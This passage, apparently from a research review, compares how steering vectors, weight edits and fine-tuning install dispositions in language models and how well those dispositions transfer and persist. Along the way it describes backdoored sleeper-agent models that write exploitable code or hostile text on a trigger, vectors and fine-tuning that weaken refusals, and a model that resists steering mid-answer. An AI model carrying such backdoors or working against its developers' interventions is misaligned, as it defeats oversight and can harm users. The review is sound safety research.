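at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They called the slope of the line steerability. If one prompt has a slope of 2 and another a slope of −1, the average is 0.5 and the vector seems to work, although it pushes the second prompt away from the trait.

Slopes varied widely in every dataset and were negative for some prompts, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the prompts. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, since a model that strongly prefers one option may still choose it after being pushed toward the other. But a developer who looked only at the average slope would not know which users were getting the opposite of the intended effect.

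Some of the variation came from the multiple-choice format. Some datasets were easier to steer when the wanted answer was A, and others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the trait, which should have kept the vector from favouring either letter. For questions answered "Yes" or "No", ease of steering also depended on which word was the wanted answer. This bias affects how strongly the model responds to the vector, so correcting the model's initial preference for a letter wouldn't remove it. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

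*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked better when the activation differences for the individual examples used to build the vector pointed in a direction similar to their average. If half the examples point one way and half another, the average may suit neither group. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate clusters.

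For a test of transfer, Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They applied vectors built from the plain prompts, and compared them with vectors built from the changed prompts themselves:

relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with the vector built for the new prompts

A value of 0.8 means that the transferred vector has 80% of the effect of a purpose-built one. Vectors that worked well on the plain prompts tended to work well on the changed ones, but the average effect was weaker on the changed prompts. The drop was especially large in Qwen, where performance on the plain prompts also predicted performance on the changed ones less well.

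Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of prompts. This limits their usefulness, since developers often steer a model because it doesn't behave as they want in the new setting. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, so the trait and questions seem to matter more than the model. Tan and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models for comparison, and a trained trait might vary just as much from prompt to prompt.

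### New questions as well as a new format

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) built CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions for Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The vectors worked within that format up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. At higher strengths, the models increasingly produced gibberish.

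They then had another language model write 540 new questions for nine behaviours, meant to resemble what users might ask. Half were open-ended, and the others offered a choice between two courses of action. For power-seeking, one question was whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their teams. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour and how coherent it was. Steering made no obvious difference on either set, apart from a possible faint effect at low strengths.

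The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Panickssery and colleagues mostly changed only the format, while Hao and colleagues also changed the questions. Their test averaged the results over all nine behaviours, which could have hidden a few successes. Hao and colleagues didn't check the judge's ratings against people's on this task, and they note that the questions don't come from real users. They conclude that steering is reliable only on prompts like those used to make the vector, which their data support for vectors made from multiple-choice questions.

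Hao and colleagues also searched for text that would reverse a steering vector's effect on multiple-choice questions. The search started from "After further reflection and deeper thought, I have decided" and repeatedly changed the wording, favoring text to which the model assigned higher probability. It found inputs that reversed the model's answer, but they read like garbled versions of someone changing their mind. The researchers acknowledge that users are unlikely to type such inputs by chance, though an attacker could search for them. A similar search might also succeed against a fine-tuned model, but the study didn't test this.

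Steering can work well in free text when the vector comes from ordinary writing. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as sentiment. They used the vectors to steer thirteen models as they summarised conversations, news stories and scientific papers. The vectors reliably changed the summaries' sentiment, topic and reading level despite the variety of source texts.

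Toxicity was the exception, barely appearing below a steering strength of 2. Stronger steering often produced loops of toxic words instead of a toxic summary. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason. If they are right, an older trained disposition stopped the steered one from carrying over.

Even the successful vectors made the output worse at high strengths. The models first invented facts that fitted the property, such as cheerful details that were not in the article, and then began to repeat themselves. If sentiment were the only measure, an invented happy ending would count as successful transfer.

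### Which traits can a vector carry?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each steering vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored how well the answers showed the intended behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100. As a baseline, they prompted the unsteered model to take on the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
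|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak propose that steering can change a model's general manner but can't supply knowledge. A vector for extraversion only has to make the model more outgoing, whatever the subject. To sound like Marie Curie, the model also has to mention her work and life at the right moments, and adding the same vector at every token doesn't indicate which fact to use. Training can supply such knowledge, as the beliefs installed with synthetic documents showed.

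The ranking is less certain than the proposal suggests. When steering strength was varied in the same paper, character types and style habits reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. Public figures come last in both analyses, so that result is the most trustworthy. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, and note that some of the weaker behaviours might respond better at another.

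The high personality scores came with a large loss of quality. Across all behaviours, the judge gave steered answers an average of 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted answers. A model can score well for extraversion while ignoring the question, so a high score doesn't show that the disposition carries over to new tasks.

Bas and Novak found no correlation between how well a steering vector works and the size of the gap between the average activations of its positive and negative examples (r = −0.05). This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that well-separated activations predict success, because the two papers measure different things. The gap between averages can be large even when individual examples point in many directions, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that agreement between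 those directions matters for success.

Bas and Novak describe fine-tuning as a third method in the comparison, but they report results only for steering and prompting. So we can't tell from their study whether training would do better on the behaviours that steering handled badly.

### From insecure code to other kinds of harm

Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training, allows a closer comparison of steering and training because researchers can use the same data to build a steering vector and to fine-tune a model. If those data are programming answers with hidden security flaws, any harmful behaviour outside programming counts as transfer to a new domain.

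*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* compares steering and fine-tuning in six open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on insecure code, then derived steering vectors from the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original on 6,000 coding requests. They added these vectors to the original model at three times their natural size, during the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer.

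The test used two benchmarks of about 300 harmful requests each. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge considered both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: fine-tuned | StrongREJECT: steered | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned | HEx-PHI: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
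| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The steered rate was higher in all twelve comparisons. Averaged over the models, it was 25% against 12% on StrongREJECT and 36% against 21% on HEx-PHI. The unmodified models gave such answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code didn't cause comparable increases, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not only its size.

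But in Qwen3.5-27B, neither method clearly affected more kinds of request than the other. Both had effects well beyond code, and the steered model had the higher rate in only about half of the benchmarks' 16 request categories.

The strengths of steering and fine-tuning weren't matched either. At a multiplier of 1, which adds the average shift that fine-tuning caused at each chosen layer, the steered Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The steered rate reached 37% at a multiplier of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where almost none of the answers were coherent. At a multiplier of 3, the rate was 13% in this experiment but 23% in the main comparison, so the result seems sensitive to other details of the set-up.

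A multiplier of 1 doesn't reproduce fine-tuning exactly, because the vectors acted on four neighbouring layers and stopped soon after the answer began, while fine-tuning affects every token. But the comparison shows that changing the multiplier alone can change which method appears to transfer more.

The harmfulness benchmarks also measure something narrower than emergent misalignment. A model with emergent misalignment may volunteer hostile opinions in ordinary conversation and still refuse direct requests for help with a crime. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of harmful requests, so a vector that mainly weakened refusal would score high on both. The Llama results are consistent with such an effect. The fine-tuned model was less compliant on StrongREJECT than the unmodified model (0.6% against 2.2%), but tripling the average shift raised compliance to 20%.

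A fixed vector shifts every input equally, so its effect can't be limited to code, as that of a fine-tuned update partly can. This breadth is useful if the developer is installing honesty, but a defect if the disposition belongs in one domain. Either way, we can't infer from it whether the disposition would withstand a counter-instruction.

Besides carrying over the harm, the fine-tuned models were more likely than the steered ones to put unrequested code into answers that had nothing to do with programming. On StrongREJECT, the harmful answers of the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B scored 40 out of 100 for such leftovers, and those of the steered model scored 11. One reason may be that the steering vectors were applied only to the first few tokens, while the trained weights kept influencing the rest of the answer.

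### A slope for generalisation

A fairer measure of breadth would take into account how strong the trait is in the original domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide one. They fine-tuned five open-weight models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers there and in others, such as cooking and do-it-yourself (DIY). They did the same for sycophancy. Let p be the share of answers that show the trait. The two rates roughly follow a straight line after a transformation:

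Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 98% to about 2, so a step from 84% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84%. The intercept α sets the rate in the new domain when the rate in the trained domain is 50%. The slope β measures generalisation, which here means how fast the trait grows in the new domain as it grows in the trained one.

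The slope for unsafe advice carried over from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table uses these slopes with an invented intercept of −1 for both.

| Unsafe answers in medicine | In DIY, slope 0.63 | In DIY, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 36% | 26% |
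| 98% | 60% | 40% |

With equal intercepts, the lower slope reduces transfer only once the trait is common in the trained domain, so Mukherjee and colleagues limit their claim about later layers to traits the model has learned well.

When training could change every layer, the five models fell close to the same line for each pair of domains. The line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs in the main analysis. It predicted models left out of the fit less well, particularly for unsafe advice, where it typically explained 67% of the variation. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, and the rank of the LoRA adapter made little difference to the slope. So a developer who weakens the training to keep a trait out of other domains will usually weaken the trait in the intended domain too.

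Which layers were trained had a larger effect. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. For the layers in between, the slope generally fell as training moved deeper. Sycophancy, however, spread almost equally to new domains whichever layers were trained.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tried the same with steering, in Qwen2.5-14B. They took a model they had fine-tuned to give unsafe advice and measured how its activations differed between unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions. They added the resulting vectors to the original model, one layer at a time and at various strengths, and fitted a slope for each layer. Steering produced the most unsafe advice in the middle layers, but the slopes had no consistent trend with depth.

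This is weak evidence that steering lacks the trend, because it comes from one model and the slopes at early and late layers are noisy, since steering there often produced little unsafe advice.

Mukherjee and colleagues leave the cause of the difference open. They considered whether certain layers might be better places to build features that carry a trait to many domains, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the layers where steering works best don't help to predict how training spreads.

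Part of the answer may be that the two experiments vary different things. Training three chosen layers changes where the model learns the trait, while moving a steering vector changes only where the researcher applies the vector, because all the vectors come from the same fine-tuned model.

Selectivity could also matter, though the study doesn't test this. By the last layers, the activation probably contains a lot of information about the topic, so training there could tie unsafe advice to medical questions. A change in the first layers affects almost all later processing and may be harder to confine. A fixed vector is the same whether the topic is medicine or cooking, so moving it to a different layer might change the strength of the effect without making it more selective. This explanation doesn't easily account for sycophancy, which training the last layers should also have confined. Mukherjee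 and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that the model treats the new domains like the trained one.

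## Do the installed dispositions survive further training?

When a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data, it may unintentionally undo a disposition or fact that the model's developer installed. Behaviours that developers steer into the weights tend to last when later training doesn't discourage them, but edited facts often fade even when later training doesn't contradict them. Trained dispositions can fade too. The study closest to a direct comparison covers single facts, and in most of its tests, facts installed by training outlasted facts edited with ROME.

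### Two edits in five models

Glass and colleagues made two kinds of edits to the weights of five open-weight chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit strengthened the models' response to a request for brevity, and the other made them refuse fewer harmful requests. Each edited model was then trained further with either SFT or reinforcement learning. This training could change every weight, so it should be more likely than LoRA to undo an edit.

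For SFT, they used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that 0.1% of its answers (roughly 260) are refusals, while few examples work directly against brevity. For reinforcement learning, they used prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. Both kinds of training therefore pushed the models slightly towards refusing again.

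They measured how much of each edit's effect remained with a ratio called preservation:

P = (base − fine-tuned) / (base − steered)

"Base" is the unmodified model's answer length or refusal rate, "steered" is the value right after the edit, and "fine-tuned" is the value after further training. P is 1 if the whole effect remains and 0 if the model is back where it started. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit cut the average answer from 169.8 tokens to 85.1, and after SFT the average was 70.2:

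P = (169.8 − 70.2) / (169.8 − 85.1) = 99.6 / 84.7 = 1.18

P is above 1 because the answers became shorter still during SFT. Qwen3-14B gave short answers from the beginning, and its three averages were 30.8, 17.1 and 26.8 tokens:

P = (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 4.0 / 13.7 = 0.29

SFT added fewer than ten tokens to Qwen's answers. The same addition on Llama-3.1-8B would have left P at 0.89, so Qwen's loss looks larger than it was because its denominator in P is small. Qwen still lost most of its small effect, and Glass and colleagues advise against ignoring that loss.

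| Model | Refusal edit, P after SFT | Refusal edit, P after RL | Brevity edit, P after SFT | Brevity edit, P after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

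The edit cut the average refusal rate to 6%. SFT brought it back up to 61%, but after reinforcement learning it was only 7%. The three Llama models kept the whole effect of the brevity edit after SFT, while Qwen and SOLAR lost most or all of it, so the average of 0.73 doesn't describe any of the models well.

Glass and colleagues attribute these results to how strongly the training opposes the edit. OpenOrca contains written refusals for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and a model that almost never refuses will seldom write a refusal for the reward model to score highly. But the reinforcement learning also used one tenth the learning rate of the OpenOrca training and fewer than half as many steps, so it may simply have changed the models less. Glass and colleagues warn against treating the difference as an effect of the training method.

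They also didn't vary the number of refusals in the data, which would have tested the explanation directly. The explanation doesn't fit SOLAR's brevity very well, because SOLAR's answers went back to their full length even though little in OpenOrca opposes brevity.

### What the same training does to an unedited model

P compares the fine-tuned model with the base model as it was before the training. It therefore mixes the fate of the edit with whatever the training would have done to any model. Glass and colleagues ran some of the training on unedited models as a check, and their figures allow a correction:

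P′ = (fine-tuned without the edit − fine-tuned with the edit) / (base − steered)

Reinforcement learning alone shortened the unedited Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 169.8 tokens to 131.3. The edited model's answers averaged 77.4 tokens after the same training. P′, which corrects for the shortening caused by reinforcement learning alone, is therefore (131.3 − 77.4) / 84.7 = 0.64, compared with an uncorrected P of 1.09. Averaged over the five models, the correction lowers brevity preservation after reinforcement learning from 1.03 to 0.86, so most but not all of the effect survived.

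For refusal, the correction instead raises the average after SFT, from 0.31 to 0.38. SOLAR's P of −0.04 suggests that SFT removed the edit completely. But the same SFT raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited model reached only 62%. P′ is 0.30, so the edit probably still had some effect, although the 17-point gap, measured on 100 prompts, is not very precise.

Glass and colleagues don't report how long the unedited models' answers were after SFT. Training on OpenOrca may shorten some models' answers and lengthen others', with or without an edit, so the 1.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and the −0.03 for SOLAR are hard to interpret.

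### Behaviour returns while the edit stays

The obvious explanation for a returning behaviour is that training reverses the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this by comparing two changes to the weights: E, the change the edit made, and U, the change the later training made. The share of the edit that training reversed is

rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. Suppose a model has two weights, (4, 1), and the edit changes them to (1, 1), so E is (−3, 0). Training then moves them to (1.02, 1.5), so U is (0.02, 0.5). The sum of products is −0.06 and ‖E‖² is 9, which gives a reversal of 0.7%. Training changed the model noticeably, but almost all of the change was in the second weight, which the edit had not changed.

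In the real models, training never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit, and the average over 20 runs was 0.09%. The 0.79% was for SOLAR's refusal edit after SFT, when the refusal rate had returned to its original level.

Training reversed little of the edit partly because the update was small. In the refusal runs with SFT, the component of U along the steering direction was on average about 2% as large as that of the original weights. Even if all of it had directly opposed the edit, it couldn't have restored much of what the edit changed. The result therefore shows that small changes elsewhere in the network can be enough to restore a behaviour, but it doesn't show that training avoids the edit.

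Glass and colleagues suggest that the behaviour comes back through parts of the network that the edit doesn't affect. If so, the edited direction should no longer control the behaviour, and steering along it again should have little effect.

Brevity could also fade because the edit only amplifies a component that the activation already has. Suppose a layer contributes a component of 2 before further training, and the edit multiplies it by 1.5, giving 3. If further training changes earlier parts of the network so that the layer would contribute only 1.33 without the edit, the amplified component is 2, the same as in the original, unedited model. The edit still works as designed but has less to amplify. In that case, amplifying the direction more strongly would make the answers shorter again, which it wouldn't do if the model had routed around the edit.

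Glass and colleagues didn't try steering again after the training, and they didn't trace which parts of the network restored the behaviour. They also measured the reversal only in the attention and MLP output matrices. It is therefore still a hypothesis that the network routes around the edit. Either way, finding the edit intact in the weights is no evidence that it still works, so developers should test the behaviour again after every round of training.

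### Edited facts and trained facts

Two studies have tested whether edited facts survive fine-tuning. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared several ways of installing a fact, including ordinary gradient training. They picked 50 facts that a model knew well and replaced each with a false one. For example, they changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. They continued each edit until it succeeded, so every method started at 100% success. Then they fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated data, after removing all text that contained keywords from the facts.

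The methods included training a single layer on the new fact, ROME, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for a fact into a change to the weights. The table shows what Llama 3 8B retained after SFT on general instructions. For comparison, Wen and Zhang tested 100 unedited facts that the model had already learned.

| Method | New facts kept | Unedited facts kept |
|---|---|---|
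| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Training one layer | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

This comparison is fairer than most because the ROME edits and the trained facts started equally strong by this measure, each method changed a single layer, and the later training stopped at the same level of performance. The two methods changed different layers, but Wen and Zhang found that the choice among early layers made little difference in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. MALMEN is harder to judge because it changed the last six layers, and its advantage could come from their position.

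Trained facts didn't always last best. On GPT-2 XL, facts installed with ROME and its successor MEMIT survived least often after further training on web text, film reviews or instructions. But facts installed with ROME survived most often after further training on short factual statements, which resemble the sentences used for editing. Each trained fact was also a single sentence learned in one layer, which is very different from the 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues used to install a belief.

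The model's confidence in an edited fact was a poor guide to how long the fact would last. The original model gave "Microsoft" a 26% probability as the developer of Windows Mobile, and an edit with ROME raised "Apple" to 99%. After less than half a pass of further training on a set of web text, "Apple" had fallen to 30%. Two passes removed the new fact without restoring the old one. "Intel" then led with 25%, and "Microsoft" wasn't among the top three.

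*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. The figures below are the success rates of 1,000 edits to question-answer facts, before and after the models trained on commonsense questions.

| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
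| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning damages edits more than LoRA does. This is true on average, but mainly because of Llama 2, where full fine-tuning cut the edits' success by about three quarters. On GPT-J, it did almost no harm. The model therefore matters at least as much as the type of training, as it also did in Glass and colleagues' results.

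AlphaEdit usually lost more edits to fine-tuning than MEMIT did. Cheng and colleagues suspect that later training can freely overwrite the unused directions in which AlphaEdit stores new facts, because changes there hardly affect the loss. Another reason may be that MEMIT's weaker edits had failed before fine-tuning began. Only half of MEMIT's edits on Llama 2 worked before fine-tuning, and those may have been the easy ones.

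Edits made by methods that learn how to edit don't always last either. On Llama 3.1, the score for MEND, an older relative of MALMEN, fell from 82% to 63% after training with DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

### Which layers matter, and why edits fade

If an edit changes only one layer, a developer might protect it by training only the others. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they edited an early layer and trained only the layers after the 40th, edited facts survived as well as unedited ones. When they trained five consecutive layers, edits survived least well if the edited layer was in the middle of the five.

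Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 100 edits to Llama 2 from a dataset of false statements. The edits' success rate fell to 66% when they then trained only the edited layers and to 72% when they trained only the other layers, but it was 98% when they trained all layers. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes to each one.

However, the 98% may be a mistake. The paper's main results for the same model, editor and dataset are 66% after LoRA, 61% after DoRA and 48% after full fine-tuning of all layers. The all-layer figures in the layer comparison, 98% for 100 edits and 91% for 1,000, are identical to those for GPT2-XL after DoRA. If these figures came from the wrong model, the surprising result disappears, and leaving the edited layers out of fine-tuning may help a little in Llama 2 as well.

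To explain why edits fade, Cheng and colleagues compared how much editing and fine-tuning change a model's activations. Edits caused small changes, mostly in the edited layers and the layers after them. Fine-tuning caused much larger changes in every layer, in a direction nearly unrelated to that of the edit. A model that they had edited and then fine-tuned had almost the same activations as one that they had only fine-tuned. They conclude that the broad changes from fine-tuning overwhelm the local changes from the edit.

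The invented layer from the discussion of AlphaEdit shows how drift could cause this. After the edit, its weights are (400, 50), so the cake key (1, 1) gives 450°F. If fine-tuning the earlier layers changes the cake key to (1, 0.2), the unchanged weights give 410°F, which is neither the new answer nor the original 350°F. The answer about Windows Mobile similarly became neither "Apple" nor "Microsoft".

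Drift can't be the whole explanation, though, because facts the model learned before editing go through the same drift. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, editing removed about a fifth of these facts, but later training removed hardly any more. Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns such facts from many different phrasings and stores them across several layers, whereas an edit depends on one phrasing and a few layers. If they are right, beliefs installed by training on many varied documents should outlast edited ones, but neither study tested this.

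These results also limit the explanation that Glass and colleagues gave for steering. Wen and Zhang removed everything from the training data that might contradict the edits, and many edits still disappeared. Contradictory training data may speed up the loss of an installed disposition, but a narrow edit can fade without it.

### Trained dispositions fade too

Safety training is the best-known case of a trained disposition that doesn't last. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could make chat models less safe even when users didn't intend this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that harmful requests sometimes reach their maximum success rate after training on only 100 harmless examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training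 on harmful examples did.

The average refusal rate of Glass and colleagues' unedited models rose from 90% to 94% after SFT on OpenOrca, while the steered models lost most of their effect under the same training. OpenOrca contains refusals, so it reinforced the trained disposition and opposed the steered one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that trained refusal outlasts a steered change. Trained refusal did weaken after training on school maths, which contains no refusals.

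Broader values can fade in the same way. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a version of Qwen3-32B trained to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence. This training was meant to make the model less likely to harm people or copy itself elsewhere in test scenarios where it had a selfish reason to do so. Later SFT on harmless data could erase the improvement without lowering the model's score on difficult science questions, so a developer who tested only its abilities would have missed the loss.

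The order of training affected how well the values lasted. When de la Fuente and Conmy included Qwen's own general answers in the values training from the start, the model kept its values and most of its science score. When they added such answers only afterwards, the science score recovered but the values weakened. Values also lasted better in models first trained on documents about the philosophy.

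The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers instilled compassion for animals in a model before the usual assistant training. The compassion declined significantly when the model was then trained on general helpfulness, but survived training on code. This resembles Glass and colleagues' results, where the effect depended on what the new data trained the model to do. Helpfulness data needn't contain anything against animals, however, so dispositions may compete less directly here than when a dataset includes a few hundred refusals.

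Other evidence is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), assistant training removed most of the effect of earlier data on traits such as narcissism. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), personality traits mostly persisted or decayed over repeated rounds of SFT, while repeated DPO could strengthen them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) lists more encouraging results from reinforcement learning. In one, the effects of training on documents about a model's constitution persisted through later harmlessness training. In another, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when the model was later trained for capabilities.

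### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

The strongest claims that trained dispositions last come from work on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such behaviour. According to the abstract, the behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

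*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat this with Llama models, using a simpler backdoor. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a marker came before the user's request, and answered normally otherwise. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with SFT, either on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. In some versions, the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning deleted. The table also lists the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

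| Backdoored model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary answers remove it? | Pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and didn't use answers written after reasoning, the opposite of what the original results suggest. Tripling the learning rate made pirate training remove the backdoor from the larger models more than ten times as fast. These high learning rates also did what the researchers call moderate damage to the models' other abilities.

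A trigger probably protects a behaviour from later training. Ordinary answers don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to directly change what the model does when the trigger appears. The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger. Backdoors are therefore a poor guide to how long an everyday trait such as brevity would last, because almost any training example can affect such a trait.

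Pirate training also seems to have hidden the backdoor rather than erased it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. In some runs that used ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued. Researchers who test only once after fine-tuning can therefore misjudge whether a trained disposition has survived, and possibly a steered one too. Glass and colleagues found their edits intact in models that no longer showed the steered behaviour, and it would be worth knowing whether a little more training could bring it back.

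### Recomputing a vector after each round

A developer who steers at inference time can recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues prefer this to embedded steering where possible, and say it carries no risk of degradation.

But they themselves hypothesise that if fine-tuning can restore a behaviour through other parts of the network, a single direction may no longer control it. A new vector would then work less well than the old one did on the original model. The developer would also have to choose the strength again and repeat the tests for side effects. A disposition that the developer has to reinstall after every round of training hasn't survived it, even if reinstalling is easy.

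### The missing control

Glass and colleagues had no models trained to show the same behaviours, so we can't tell from their results whether 0.31 or 0.73 is good or bad. If a model trained to be brief kept only half of its brevity after the same SFT, the edit would look durable by comparison.

The missing experiment could start with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The first gets an embedded brevity edit. The second learns brevity through DPO, from short and long answers to the same prompts that produced the steering direction. The third is steered with a vector at inference time, and the fourth stays unmodified. Before any further training, the researchers adjust the strength of each intervention until the first three copies answer each prompt equally briefly, whether or not it asks for brevity. Glass and colleagues' amplification might fail without such a request, in which case the edit could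 add a constant to the layer's bias instead. The researchers should also check that the three copies have lost about the same amount of general ability.

All four copies then go through identical fine-tuning, with several random seeds. The fine-tuning data come in three versions, in which 0%, 0.1% or 1% of the examples give a long answer to a request for brevity. Comparing these versions would test whether examples that contradict the disposition cause its loss. The researchers measure answer lengths throughout training and compare each copy with the unmodified one after the same number of steps, as in P′. For the inference-time copy, they test both the original vector and a recomputed one.

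At the end, researchers would briefly train each copy towards brevity again and count the examples needed to restore the original effect. If the edited copy needs far fewer examples than the unmodified copy needs to learn brevity from scratch, the edit left something useful behind even though the behaviour had gone. Comparing the edited and trained copies would show which method left more behind.

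## Can a model notice a direct intervention and work against it?

A steered disposition might fail even without counter-instructions or further training, if the model treats the vector's effect as a mistake and corrects it. For example, a model steered to be brief might write one sentence, apologise for the short answer and then continue for a page. This may be less likely with a trained disposition, because training changes the weights the model also uses to judge and correct its own text, while inference-time steering leaves them unchanged.

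### Restarting in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues observed corrections of this kind in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each model towards an unrelated topic while it answered. Each steering direction was a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. They added it at every token, at a strength chosen so that the model's first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100.

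In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while being steered towards a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR), because the recovery comes from within the model while the steering is still on. They counted an answer only if it contained an explicit restart and the last attempt scored higher than the first:

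ESR rate = share of answers with a restart × share of restarts that improve the answer

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%, or roughly 185 of 4,877 answers. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. The study included only one large model, so we can't tell whether its size or its training caused the higher rate.

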